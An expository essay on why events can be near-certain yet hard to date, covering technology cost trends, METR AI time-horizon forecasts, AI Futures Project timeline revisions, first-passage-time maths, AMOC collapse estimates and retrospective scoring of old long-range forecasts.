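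Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, the noise. Shocks accumulate, because after a bad year the cost carries on falling from its new, higher level and does not catch up. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is roughly proportional to

τ + τ²/m.

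The τ term comes from the accumulated shocks and the τ²/m term from slight error in the estimated drift, which adds more error the further ahead the forecaster looks. With five yearly changes, the typical error 20 years ahead is about nine times the error one year ahead. With 33, it is less than six times, and it would still be 4.5 times if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The actual errors grew with distance as the formula implies, but they were larger than expected until Farmer and Lafond allowed for good and bad years to come in runs.

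One forecast used 33 yearly changes in solar module prices to project forward from 2013, when modules cost $0.82 per watt. Its median for 2030 is about $0.15, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.18. It gives only a 5% chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than in 2013, so the direction of the price was much easier to forecast than its level.

The same method can estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. Suppose a rival cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and its price stays flat. Solar should catch up after about 11 years, in 2024, but the chance that it is cheaper that year is only 50%. By 2030 the chance rises to about 72%.

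Dividing an error in cost by the drift, or average yearly improvement, gives the error in the date. For solar modules, a typical yearly shock was one and a half times as large as a typical year's progress, so one such shock moves the date for any target price by about 18 months. For transistors, which improved five times as fast, a typical shock moves the date by about six months. Technologies that improved faster generally had larger shocks, but they also reach a given target sooner, so fewer shocks occur before then.

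These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and a forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to drop. Progress also tended to be a little slower than forecast more than about eleven years ahead. But the alternative is usually expert opinion, and Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

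### A trend in AI

People who forecast AI progress have had a trend of this kind since 2025 from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI system and estimates the system's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works, since AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

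In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work for one person, would take log₂(167/27), or 2.6, more doublings. At 3.6 months each, these would take 9.5 months, until September 2027. But METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled only about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the same doublings would take 18 months, until about June 2028.

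One forecast from this trend can almost be scored already. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made that January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a 60% chance of a figure between about 15 and 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median. METR had switched to new and harder tasks by then, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast looks more accurate than Cotra thought in March.

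The trend has also continued despite a prediction that it would slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argued that growth of about tenfold a year would probably not last beyond 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Growth was still at that pace in November, with a doubling every 3.6 months.

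The horizons are less certain than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human completion times were systematically wrong. An error of that size in the 27-hour figure would move the September 2027 date by about four months.

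A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the trend's earlier speed may therefore come from the way METR measures difficulty. The relationship between human time and difficulty for AI was much steadier for tasks longer than half an hour, which gives more support for extending the trend from here.

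### Which level counts as the event

The bigger weakness is the choice of threshold. Nobody has shown that anything in particular happens when the horizon reaches 167 hours. Someone who wants to know when AI could replace a company's programmers might choose a working year instead, or three:

| Target for the time horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
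|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.8 | 28 months (spring 2029) | 55 months (mid-2031) |

When growth is exponential and fast, some mistakes about the threshold change the forecast date only slightly. Being wrong by a factor of three shifts the date by 1.6 doublings, which is less than six months at the current pace. But this assumes that some time horizon is long enough. An AI might be able to do very long test tasks and still be unable to do the job.

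METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a professional's day of work. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that are hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for its employees.

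Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between AI performance on tests and on real work. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so performance on real work would lag by about 18 months if it improved as fast as test performance. Naam argues that it is improving more slowly, which would mean the lag is longer and growing.

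### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, a group whose forecasters include Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, has had to choose a threshold and has publicly changed its mind several times. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario's dates differed from both the central date of the group's model and the authors' own medians, which account for things they think the model leaves out.

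| Forecast made | Event | Source of the forecast | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Model | December 2028 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Lifland | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Lifland | Mid-2030 |
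| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Model, fitted to new evidence | February 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors | Probably during 2027 |

Some revisions change the event being forecast as well as the date, so comparing only the dates gives the wrong size for those revisions. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman coder is similar but somewhat stronger. A company has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

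In December 2025 the group introduced a new model, and Lifland's date moved later even though it was now for a different event that was slightly easier to reach. The date moved partly because the authors now thought AI had sped up its own development less in early 2025 than the scenario assumed.

By April 2026 both medians had moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had kept up METR's faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also changed his mind about the time horizon an automated coder would need at 80% success, lowering it from three years to one after a new model impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months, out of a total shift of a little over a year. The rest of the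 shift came mostly from evidence about the speed of progress.

In August the group stopped relying on time horizons alone, partly because it was unsure that any finite horizon would be enough. It gave most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of around May 2028. Kokotajlo got similar dates from METR's time horizons and from company revenue, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he guessed the inputs to all three calculations.

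The group also compares the pace of real progress with the scenario's. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group's estimate was 70–90%. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, about a year earlier than the uplift calculation suggests.

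Lifland and Halstead do not always follow their model. Lifland had put the superhuman coder more than a year later than the original model did, to allow for unknown problems. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate. In August, Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and gave 60% and 80% instead.

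The largest revision came in November, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

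The model's median for a superhuman AI researcher fell to February 2027 when the authors kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the authors' forecasts were for 2027, without committing to February. Outsiders can't properly check the new estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's range for the overall acceleration was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

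Forecasts that do not depend on a single measured trend have moved even further. According to the If Anyone Builds It website, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted in 2021 that the first "truly general AI" would arrive in 2049. In 2022 they predicted 2037, and in 2023 they predicted 2033, so the expected wait fell from 28 years to 10 in two years. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as evidence that the date is hard to predict. Two revisions in the same direction may also show that the crowd was slow to react, since forecasters who have taken all the evidence into account should not be able to predict which way they will revise next. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has revised its forecasts in both directions.

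Since August, the group has said that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its published materials implied that it had allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of the authors had assumed there would be none. Anyone planning around the forecasts has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If an event has a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2027 at full speed, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it until later, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%. The assumption also makes the forecasts harder to score, because if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, someone will have to decide whether the companies were going at full speed.

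## Why a near-certain event can have an uncertain date

The random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs also shows why an event can be certain to happen but hard to date. Steady progress adds up faster than random shocks do, so it outweighs them over a long enough period. Before then, the shocks can bring the event forward or delay it by years.

### A lake and a spillway

Suppose a lake is 10 metres below the spillway of its dam. Its level rises by 1 metre a year on average, but random variation between wet and dry years typically adds or removes about 1 metre. Call the distance to the threshold a, the drift μ and the noise σ. After t years the drift has added μt metres, while the random changes typically add up to only σ√t. After a century that is 100 metres of drift against about 10 metres of noise, so the lake has almost certainly spilled over. If the drift is positive,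 the lake has a 100% chance of eventually reaching the threshold, however large a and σ are.

The date is less certain. The lake should take about a/μ, or 10 years, to fill. By then the random changes typically come to √10, or 3.2 metres, and at 1 metre a year the lake needs 3.2 years to make up that much. This rough reasoning happens to give the exact standard deviation. The first-passage time has a distribution called the inverse Gaussian, with mean a/μ, variance aσ²/μ³ and density

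f(t) = a / (σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(a − μt)² / (2σ²t)).

*First-passage time of a Brownian motion* (2023) traces this result to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger in 1915. (Brownian motion is the continuous version of a random walk.) Tripling the noise leaves the event just as certain and the average wait the same, but makes the date much harder to predict:

| Typical random change in a year | Mean wait | Standard deviation | Median wait | 90% range |
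|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 10 years | 3.2 years | 9.5 years | 6 to 16 years |
| 3 metres | 10 years | 9.5 years | 7 years | 2 to 28 years |

For the noisier lake, a forecast of the mean wait, 10 years, has a 66% chance of being too late, because a few very long waits raise the mean. The lake also has an 11% chance of taking more than 20 years to spill. In that case, a forecast that the lake was certain to spill would seem wrong for a decade or more, even though it was right.

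Slow drift adds even more uncertainty to a date than noise does. If the calmer lake rises by half a metre a year instead of 1 metre, the mean wait doubles to 20 years, but the standard deviation nearly triples, to 8.9 years.

### No drift, or drift the other way

If the lake has no drift, it is still certain to reach the spillway, since a random walk in one dimension eventually reaches every level. With a typical yearly change of 1 metre, the median wait is 220 years. There is a 25% chance that the lake still has not spilled after 1,000 years and an 8% chance after 10,000, so knowing that it will eventually spill is of almost no use to people living below the dam. *On the excursions of drifted Brownian motion and the successive passage times* (2016) confirms that the mean wait is infinite. The chance of still waiting shrinks too slowly for the average to converge.

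If the level falls on average, the lake may never spill. The chance that it ever does is

exp(−2|μ|a/σ²).

For a lake that falls by 10 centimetres a year, with μ = −0.1, a = 10 and σ = 1, this probability is e⁻², or about 14%. Insurers have the same problem with the directions reversed. Their reserves normally grow, and they want to know the chance that a run of bad years will ever reduce those reserves to zero. *Ruin probability with Parisian delay for a spectrally negative Lévy risk process* (2010) derives the same formula for that case.

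The 14% is a ceiling like those medical statisticians estimate for relapses, but here it results from drift away from the threshold. If the falling lake does spill, the wait has exactly the same distribution as for a lake that *rises* by 10 centimetres a year, with a mean of 100 years and a standard deviation of 100 years. A spill is therefore evidence that the lake was rising, but the date of the spill adds nothing to that evidence. Dates can be weak evidence of how an event came about in other cases too. *First-passage time of a Brownian motion* constructs different random processes whose arrival times have the same distribution as those of ordinary drift and noise, so even a long list of arrival dates would not show which process had produced them.

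### A contest with two finishing lines

In a contest, the drift can favour one side, and each side has its own threshold for victory. Suppose two chess players play until one is ten wins ahead, ignoring draws, and the stronger player wins 55% of the games.

Swapping the winner of every game turns any sequence of results in which the stronger player wins the match into an equally long one in which the weaker player wins. The stronger player wins exactly ten more games than the weaker one in the original sequence, so it is (55/45)¹⁰, or 7.4, times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same whether the match lasts 10 games or 500, so the stronger player is a 7.4 to 1 favourite, with an 88% chance of winning.

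Each extra win required multiplies these odds by 55/45. If a player needs a lead of 30 wins, the odds are about 410 to 1, so the stronger player has a 99.8% chance of winning.

The length of the match is much harder to predict. The stronger player's lead grows by an average of 0.1 wins per game, and the average final lead in the ten-win match is 7.6, counting matches the weaker player wins as −10. The match should therefore last about 76 games on average, but the standard deviation is nearly 60. If the winner needs a lead of 30, the match should last about 300 games on average, with a standard deviation of about 170.

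More generally, let both thresholds be at distance b from the start, and let k = μb/σ². The favoured side wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2k)). In the chess match, k is almost exactly a tenth of the required lead:

| k | Lead required in the match | Chance of an upset | Standard deviation of the length, as a share of its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 wins | 12% | 77% |
| 3 | About 30 wins | 0.25% | 57% |
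| 5 | About 50 wins | 0.005% | 45% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the chance of an upset falls by a factor of about 2,600, while the relative uncertainty about the length falls by less than half. As k grows, the chance of an upset shrinks exponentially, but the relative uncertainty about the length shrinks only roughly as 1/√k. A small, steady advantage can therefore make an outcome easier to predict than its date, even if the player who has it doesn't plan or choose well.

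The swapping argument also shows that the length of the match is independent of who wins. A spectator who hears only that the match took 300 games should still put the odds that the stronger player won at 7.4 to 1, because the odds are the same at every length. Length and winner are no longer independent if one side starts closer to victory, as often happens in wars, because that side's wins then tend to come sooner than its losses.

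It also depends on knowing that the stronger player wins 55% of games. A spectator who thought the players might be evenly matched *should* treat a very long match as evidence that they are.

### Where the certainty comes from

The certainty in these examples comes from knowing which way the quantity drifts, that the drift will continue, and that the threshold exists and won't move. In practice, forecasters have to estimate all of this.

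Drift is hard to estimate from a short record because the standard error after T years of measurements is σ/√T. For the calmer lake, four years of records give a standard error of half a metre a year, so even an observer whose estimate matches the true drift of 1 metre a year can say only that the drift is probably between 0 and 2. The average wait is 5 years at 2 metres a year and infinite at zero. Uncertainty about the drift therefore changes the late end of a forecast far more than the early end, and if the drift might be negative, the event itself is in doubt. On the noisier lake, the observer would need 36 years of records for the same precision, and there is a 97% chance that the lake would have spilled by then. For most of the time when a forecast would be useful, the observer could not be sure from the records alone that the water was rising.

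A longer record will not help if the drift changes. Farmers might start taking water from the lake, or the climate might become drier, and forecasters could not predict either change from past levels.

The threshold can also move. If engineers raise the dam by 0.9 metres a year, the calmer lake rises only 0.1 metres a year relative to the spillway, and the mean wait grows from 10 years to 100. If they raise it by 1.1 metres a year, the chance that the lake ever spills falls from 100% to 14%. The formulas cover both cases because the dam rises at a constant speed. *Two stochastic versions of the Arps curve decline* (2024) notes that the distribution of the first-passage time is known explicitly only for a threshold that is fixed or moves at a constant speed. Sometimes nobody knows where the threshold is, as with the length of task an AI must manage before it can replace programmers.

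### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Climate scientists have run into most of these problems with the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, a system of currents that carries warm water north through the Atlantic, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. Some of them think that global warming could push it past a tipping point, after which it would collapse and be hard to restart. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated that it would reach the tipping point in 2065, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109. (They originally gave 2025 to 2095, and later issued a correction.)

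In their method, the AMOC behaves like a ball in a hollow on a hillside. After a small push, the ball rolls back. If the hollow gets shallower, the ball rolls further from the centre and takes longer to return, and once the hollow disappears, it rolls down the hill. Instruments have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. They found that the temperatures had begun to vary more and return to normal more slowly, as the ball does in a shallower hollow. They assumed that the hollow had been flattening at a constant speed since 1924, and calculated when it would be gone. The ball can also leave before then if a strong push comes when the hollow is already shallow.

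The estimated date depends heavily on how researchers process the temperatures. To remove the effect of general warming, the Ditlevsens subtracted twice the change in the global average. When they subtracted the change only once, as earlier researchers had, the central date moved from 2065 to 2123, and the interval became 2075 to 2288.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tried the method on artificial data from a system that has no tipping point, and it gave a date every time. They also applied it to other temperature records and other proxies for the AMOC. Once they allowed for errors in the data, the dates ran from 2050 to infinity. Like the range for the lake with an uncertain drift, this one is lopsided because the data can't rule out a very slow approach, and therefore a very late date.

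Those calculations predate the Ditlevsens' correction, but a newer critique uses the corrected method and reaches a similar result. Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, removed a term that steers the calculation away from small values of one parameter. The 95% interval became 2042 to 2834 with the Ditlevsens' code and 2042 to 5108 with an improved version. They also generated artificial records with known tipping dates to test how often the original intervals contained the true date. When the true date was 2174, about 15% of the intervals ended in 2109 or earlier, though a 95% interval should miss only 5% of the time. The intervals were more reliable when the true date was close to the Ditlevsens' estimate.

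The most damaging objection is that the AMOC may have no tipping point. The Ditlevsens' equation always contains one, so their method can estimate when the AMOC will tip but can't show that it won't. Morr and colleagues replaced it with a slightly more flexible equation, in which tipping is possible but not inevitable. It fitted the temperatures at least as well, and in the best fit the circulation keeps weakening smoothly. They then generated artificial records from this version, which never tips, and applied the original method to them. The tipping dates it produced clustered around the middle of this century. The 2065 estimate therefore depends on assuming that the AMOC will tip, and the temperatures alone do not support that assumption.

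The Ditlevsens chose their equation because, in several climate models, a circulation that slowly receives more fresh water weakens along the curve the equation implies and then collapses. They wrote that their result holds only if their model is approximately right. The UN's climate panel considers a collapse this century very unlikely, but the Ditlevsens point out that the climate models behind that judgement may make the AMOC too stable. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf said in response to their paper that the location of the tipping point was still very uncertain, but that evidence from several methods suggested it was much closer than scientists had thought a few years earlier. Morr and colleagues do not deny that the AMOC could collapse, and their widest interval begins in 2042.

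Some researchers have tried to warn that the AMOC could tip without predicting a date. Ben-Yami and colleagues argue that it is easier to detect that the AMOC has become less stable than to calculate when it will tip, because the loss of stability has already happened and detecting it does not require extending a trend into the future. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) use a physical measure, the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. They conclude that the AMOC is "on route to tipping" but give no date in their summary.

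Other experts doubt even this. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report on a June 2026 workshop of 61 specialists. The specialists broadly agreed that the AMOC will weaken as the planet warms, and that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world, partly because of false alarms. They disagreed about whether the AMOC can or will tip under realistic warming, and most sharply about whether it has weakened since 1850. The title of a 2026 paper, *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre*, suggests that it has not.

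The experts are therefore much surer that the AMOC will weaken than that it will tip. It can weaken gradually without crossing a tipping threshold, so evidence of weakening is not evidence that it will tip. Journalists sometimes confuse the two. According to climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026), a recent study projected that the AMOC would weaken by 51% by 2100, and some articles reported this as a more than 50% chance that it would tip this century.

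There may be no fixed temperature at which the AMOC collapses, because the speed of warming matters too, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor That Could Trigger an Atlantic Ocean Collapse* (2026), an article by Utrecht University. If two worlds reached the same temperature at different speeds, the circulation might collapse only in the one that warmed faster.

Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, adds that with realistic rates of warming, the warning signs may become detectable only long after the point of no return. Researchers also can't test their methods on earlier collapses caused by human activity, because there haven't been any. In some climate models, the circulation collapses in one simulation but survives in another that started out almost identical. The warning signs, if there are any, would be the same in both. Tiny differences in these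 simulations determine whether the collapse happens at all, whereas random shocks to the lake change only the date of the spill.

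## How old long-range forecasts scored on occurrence and on date

Researchers have no past collapses of the Atlantic circulation to test their methods on, but they do have many old forecasts about technology, population and the economy whose dates have passed. A few studies have checked such forecasts, recording separately whether each event happened and how far off the predicted date was.

One of these studies seems to confirm that people can know what is coming without knowing when. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts made with different methods. Expert opinion produced the most forecasts whose events had happened, while quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were the most accurate. They concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, and that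 quantitative methods are better for predicting when. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38–39% of the study's forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones.

Open Philanthropy later commissioned a follow-up that covered more subjects and included only forecasts for at least ten years ahead. In it, experts were the least accurate at predicting both whether events would happen and when.

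### What became of 435 forecasts

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including NASA studies, UN population projections and *The Limits to Growth*. Of the 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, the researchers could determine the outcomes of 435.

A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. If someone in 1990 forecast an event for 2000, it had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to happen within that range. Mullins excluded 12 forecasts whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years, all of them failures, which left 423.

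About 36% of the 423 forecasts succeeded. The events predicted in 236 forecasts (56%) had happened, on time or not. So about 187 forecasts failed because the event had not happened at all, and about 84 because it happened at the wrong time. When an event did happen, its predicted date was close enough 64% of the time.

On this scoring, forecasters were wrong about whether an event would happen more often than about when, contrary to the common saying. But the test of dates was generous, since a forecast 30 years ahead could miss by nine years in either direction and still pass. Some of the 187 events that had not happened may still happen, although most of the documents looked ahead to about 2000, so many of those events were already about 18 years overdue.

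The results differed widely by method:

| Method | Forecasts analysed | Event ever happened | Happened on time | Average size of date error | Average signed date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67% | 49% | 5.4 years | +0.6 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69% | 42% | 7.3 years | −0.4 years |
| Models | 107 | 59% | 38% | 5.0 years | −1.4 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 50% | 31% | 6.7 years | −0.8 years |
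| Expert opinion | 58 | 33% | 17% | 10 years | −6.3 years |

Two other methods supplied only 15 forecasts between them. Success also varied by subject. 17 of 91 forecasts about the economy succeeded, compared with 56 of 135 about population and other demographic questions.

Mullins found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, as Fye and colleagues had. Forecasters may still be biased, because the averages leave out the censored cases, which are the 44% of forecasts in Mullins's sample whose events had not happened. Any of those events that do happen will nearly always be later than forecast. The experts' figure of −6.3 years, which suggests that they were too cautious, is especially misleading because it covers only the 19 events that happened and leaves out the 39 that had not.

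### How well would guessing have done?

Mullins estimated that guesses would succeed 21% of the time. Mullins assumed that a guesser picks any date up to 36 years ahead, and that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years (36 plus 23, the largest date error left in the data). A guess ten years ahead has a seven-year window, so its chance of success is 7/59, or 12%. A guess 30 years ahead has a 19-year window and a 32% chance. The average over all distances is 21%.

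The actual success rate hardly changed with the length of the forecast. It was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 37% for more than 20. Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another, but the longer forecasts were easier to get right because their window was wider. The ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guesses of the same length. Guesses more than 20 years ahead would have succeeded about 31% of the time, so the forecasters' 37% was only slightly better.

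The 21% guess rate is doubtful for other reasons too. Most of the forecasts looked more than 20 years ahead, and for that mix of time horizons the rate is closer to 25%. But the calculation also assumes that every event will happen within the 59 years. If only 56% ever happen, as in this sample, the rate drops to about 14%. Open Philanthropy found the guess rates in both studies unconvincing.

Expert opinion, at 17%, did not beat guessing, although Mullins also states that every method did. The statistical test showed only that a method as good as guessing could have scored that low by chance. When Mullins put the 12 discarded forecasts back in, the experts' success rate was 15%, which was significantly worse than guessing, using the usual 5% level.

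### Why the experts came first in one study and last in the other

Fye and colleagues found that experts were the best at predicting whether events would happen, but in Mullins's data they were the worst. The most likely explanation is that Mullins had very few groups of experts. All but one of the expert forecasts came from one report, written by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer for the RAND Corporation in 1964, so the low score may reflect the quality of that report more than the quality of expert opinion in general.

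About a quarter of the RAND experts' forecasts reached 36 years ahead, and all of those failed. Fye and colleagues included much shorter forecasts, on which experts may do better.

The kind of event also matters. Forecasts from trends and models are often about a quantity, such as the number of people living in cities, reaching a certain level. If the quantity keeps growing, it will almost certainly reach that level eventually, so the forecast will count as having happened even if the forecaster badly misjudged the growth rate. The RAND experts forecast things like "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which population growth alone could not produce.

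Fye and colleagues describe the experts' lead as a higher *number* of forecast events that happened, which could be because experts supplied more forecasts. Together, the two studies leave open whether experts are better than other methods at predicting what will happen.

There is some evidence that experts can predict dates better than the RAND group did. TechCast, a long-running project, asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Kott and Perconti report that its forecasts ten years ahead had average errors of +3 to −1 years. But TechCast apparently also used expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%, so the forecasts were not checked against a fully independent measure.

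### What the scoring gets wrong

Open Philanthropy was disappointed with the study it had commissioned and advises against drawing major conclusions from it. The main problem is that Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of roughly when an event would *first* happen. In 1978, for example, a forecaster expected 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 to be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was close, at 58.5%. But Mullins counted the forecast as a failure because employment had already reached 55% in 1985, five years early, and the 30% rule allowed an error of only 3.6 years.

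Forecasts that something would stay the same received inconsistent scores. A 1975 forecast said which antennas NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the forecast counted as a failure, with a date error of 13 years. Other forecasts of no change received a date error of zero, although they predicted no event that could have a date. These zeros make the average date errors misleadingly small.

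Vague wording was another problem. The RAND report predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the bazooka had been in use since 1942. When a forecast seemed to describe something that already existed or had already happened, the researchers assumed that they had misunderstood what the forecaster meant. Five of the 12 forecasts that Mullins discarded were about events that, by the researchers' dating, had happened before anyone forecast them.

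Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 or over in 2000, the researchers found two sources, but these disagreed substantially and one covered only people aged 15 or over. The researchers left more than 40% of the assessable forecasts unchecked, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of information, and those might have scored better or worse than the rest.

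Few of the original forecasters had stated probabilities, so Mullins treated "will", "likely" and "probably" alike, as predictions that the event would happen. Given the 56% success rate, the forecasters were badly overconfident if they were certain, but nearly right if they usually meant a chance of about 60%.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future* (2002), Richard Albright asked a panel to rate the list.

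Muehlhauser (2017), who examined the results for Open Philanthropy, reports that eight experts independently rated each innovation from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), with 3 for something that might still happen. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% met that standard. The use of computers by businesses was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

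Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims on the list. They could have meant that they expected that share of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought that share had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range allows probabilities as high as 83%, so they must have put the 100 innovations on the main list above that. If they gave each one 92% and 45% happened, their Brier score was 0.47, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%.

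Mullins included the same book and found that 12 of 32 forecasts from it (38%) succeeded. The two studies agree despite using different rules, which is some evidence that the book's poor record is not due to how Mullins scored dates.

Albright found that about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. Albright suggested that computing already showed steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

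### Why a 76% score and a 14% score can both be right

Kott and Perconti found that forecasts of military technology did much better. They collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A tested prototype anywhere in the world, a product on sale or a system in experimental use was enough. The scientists could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

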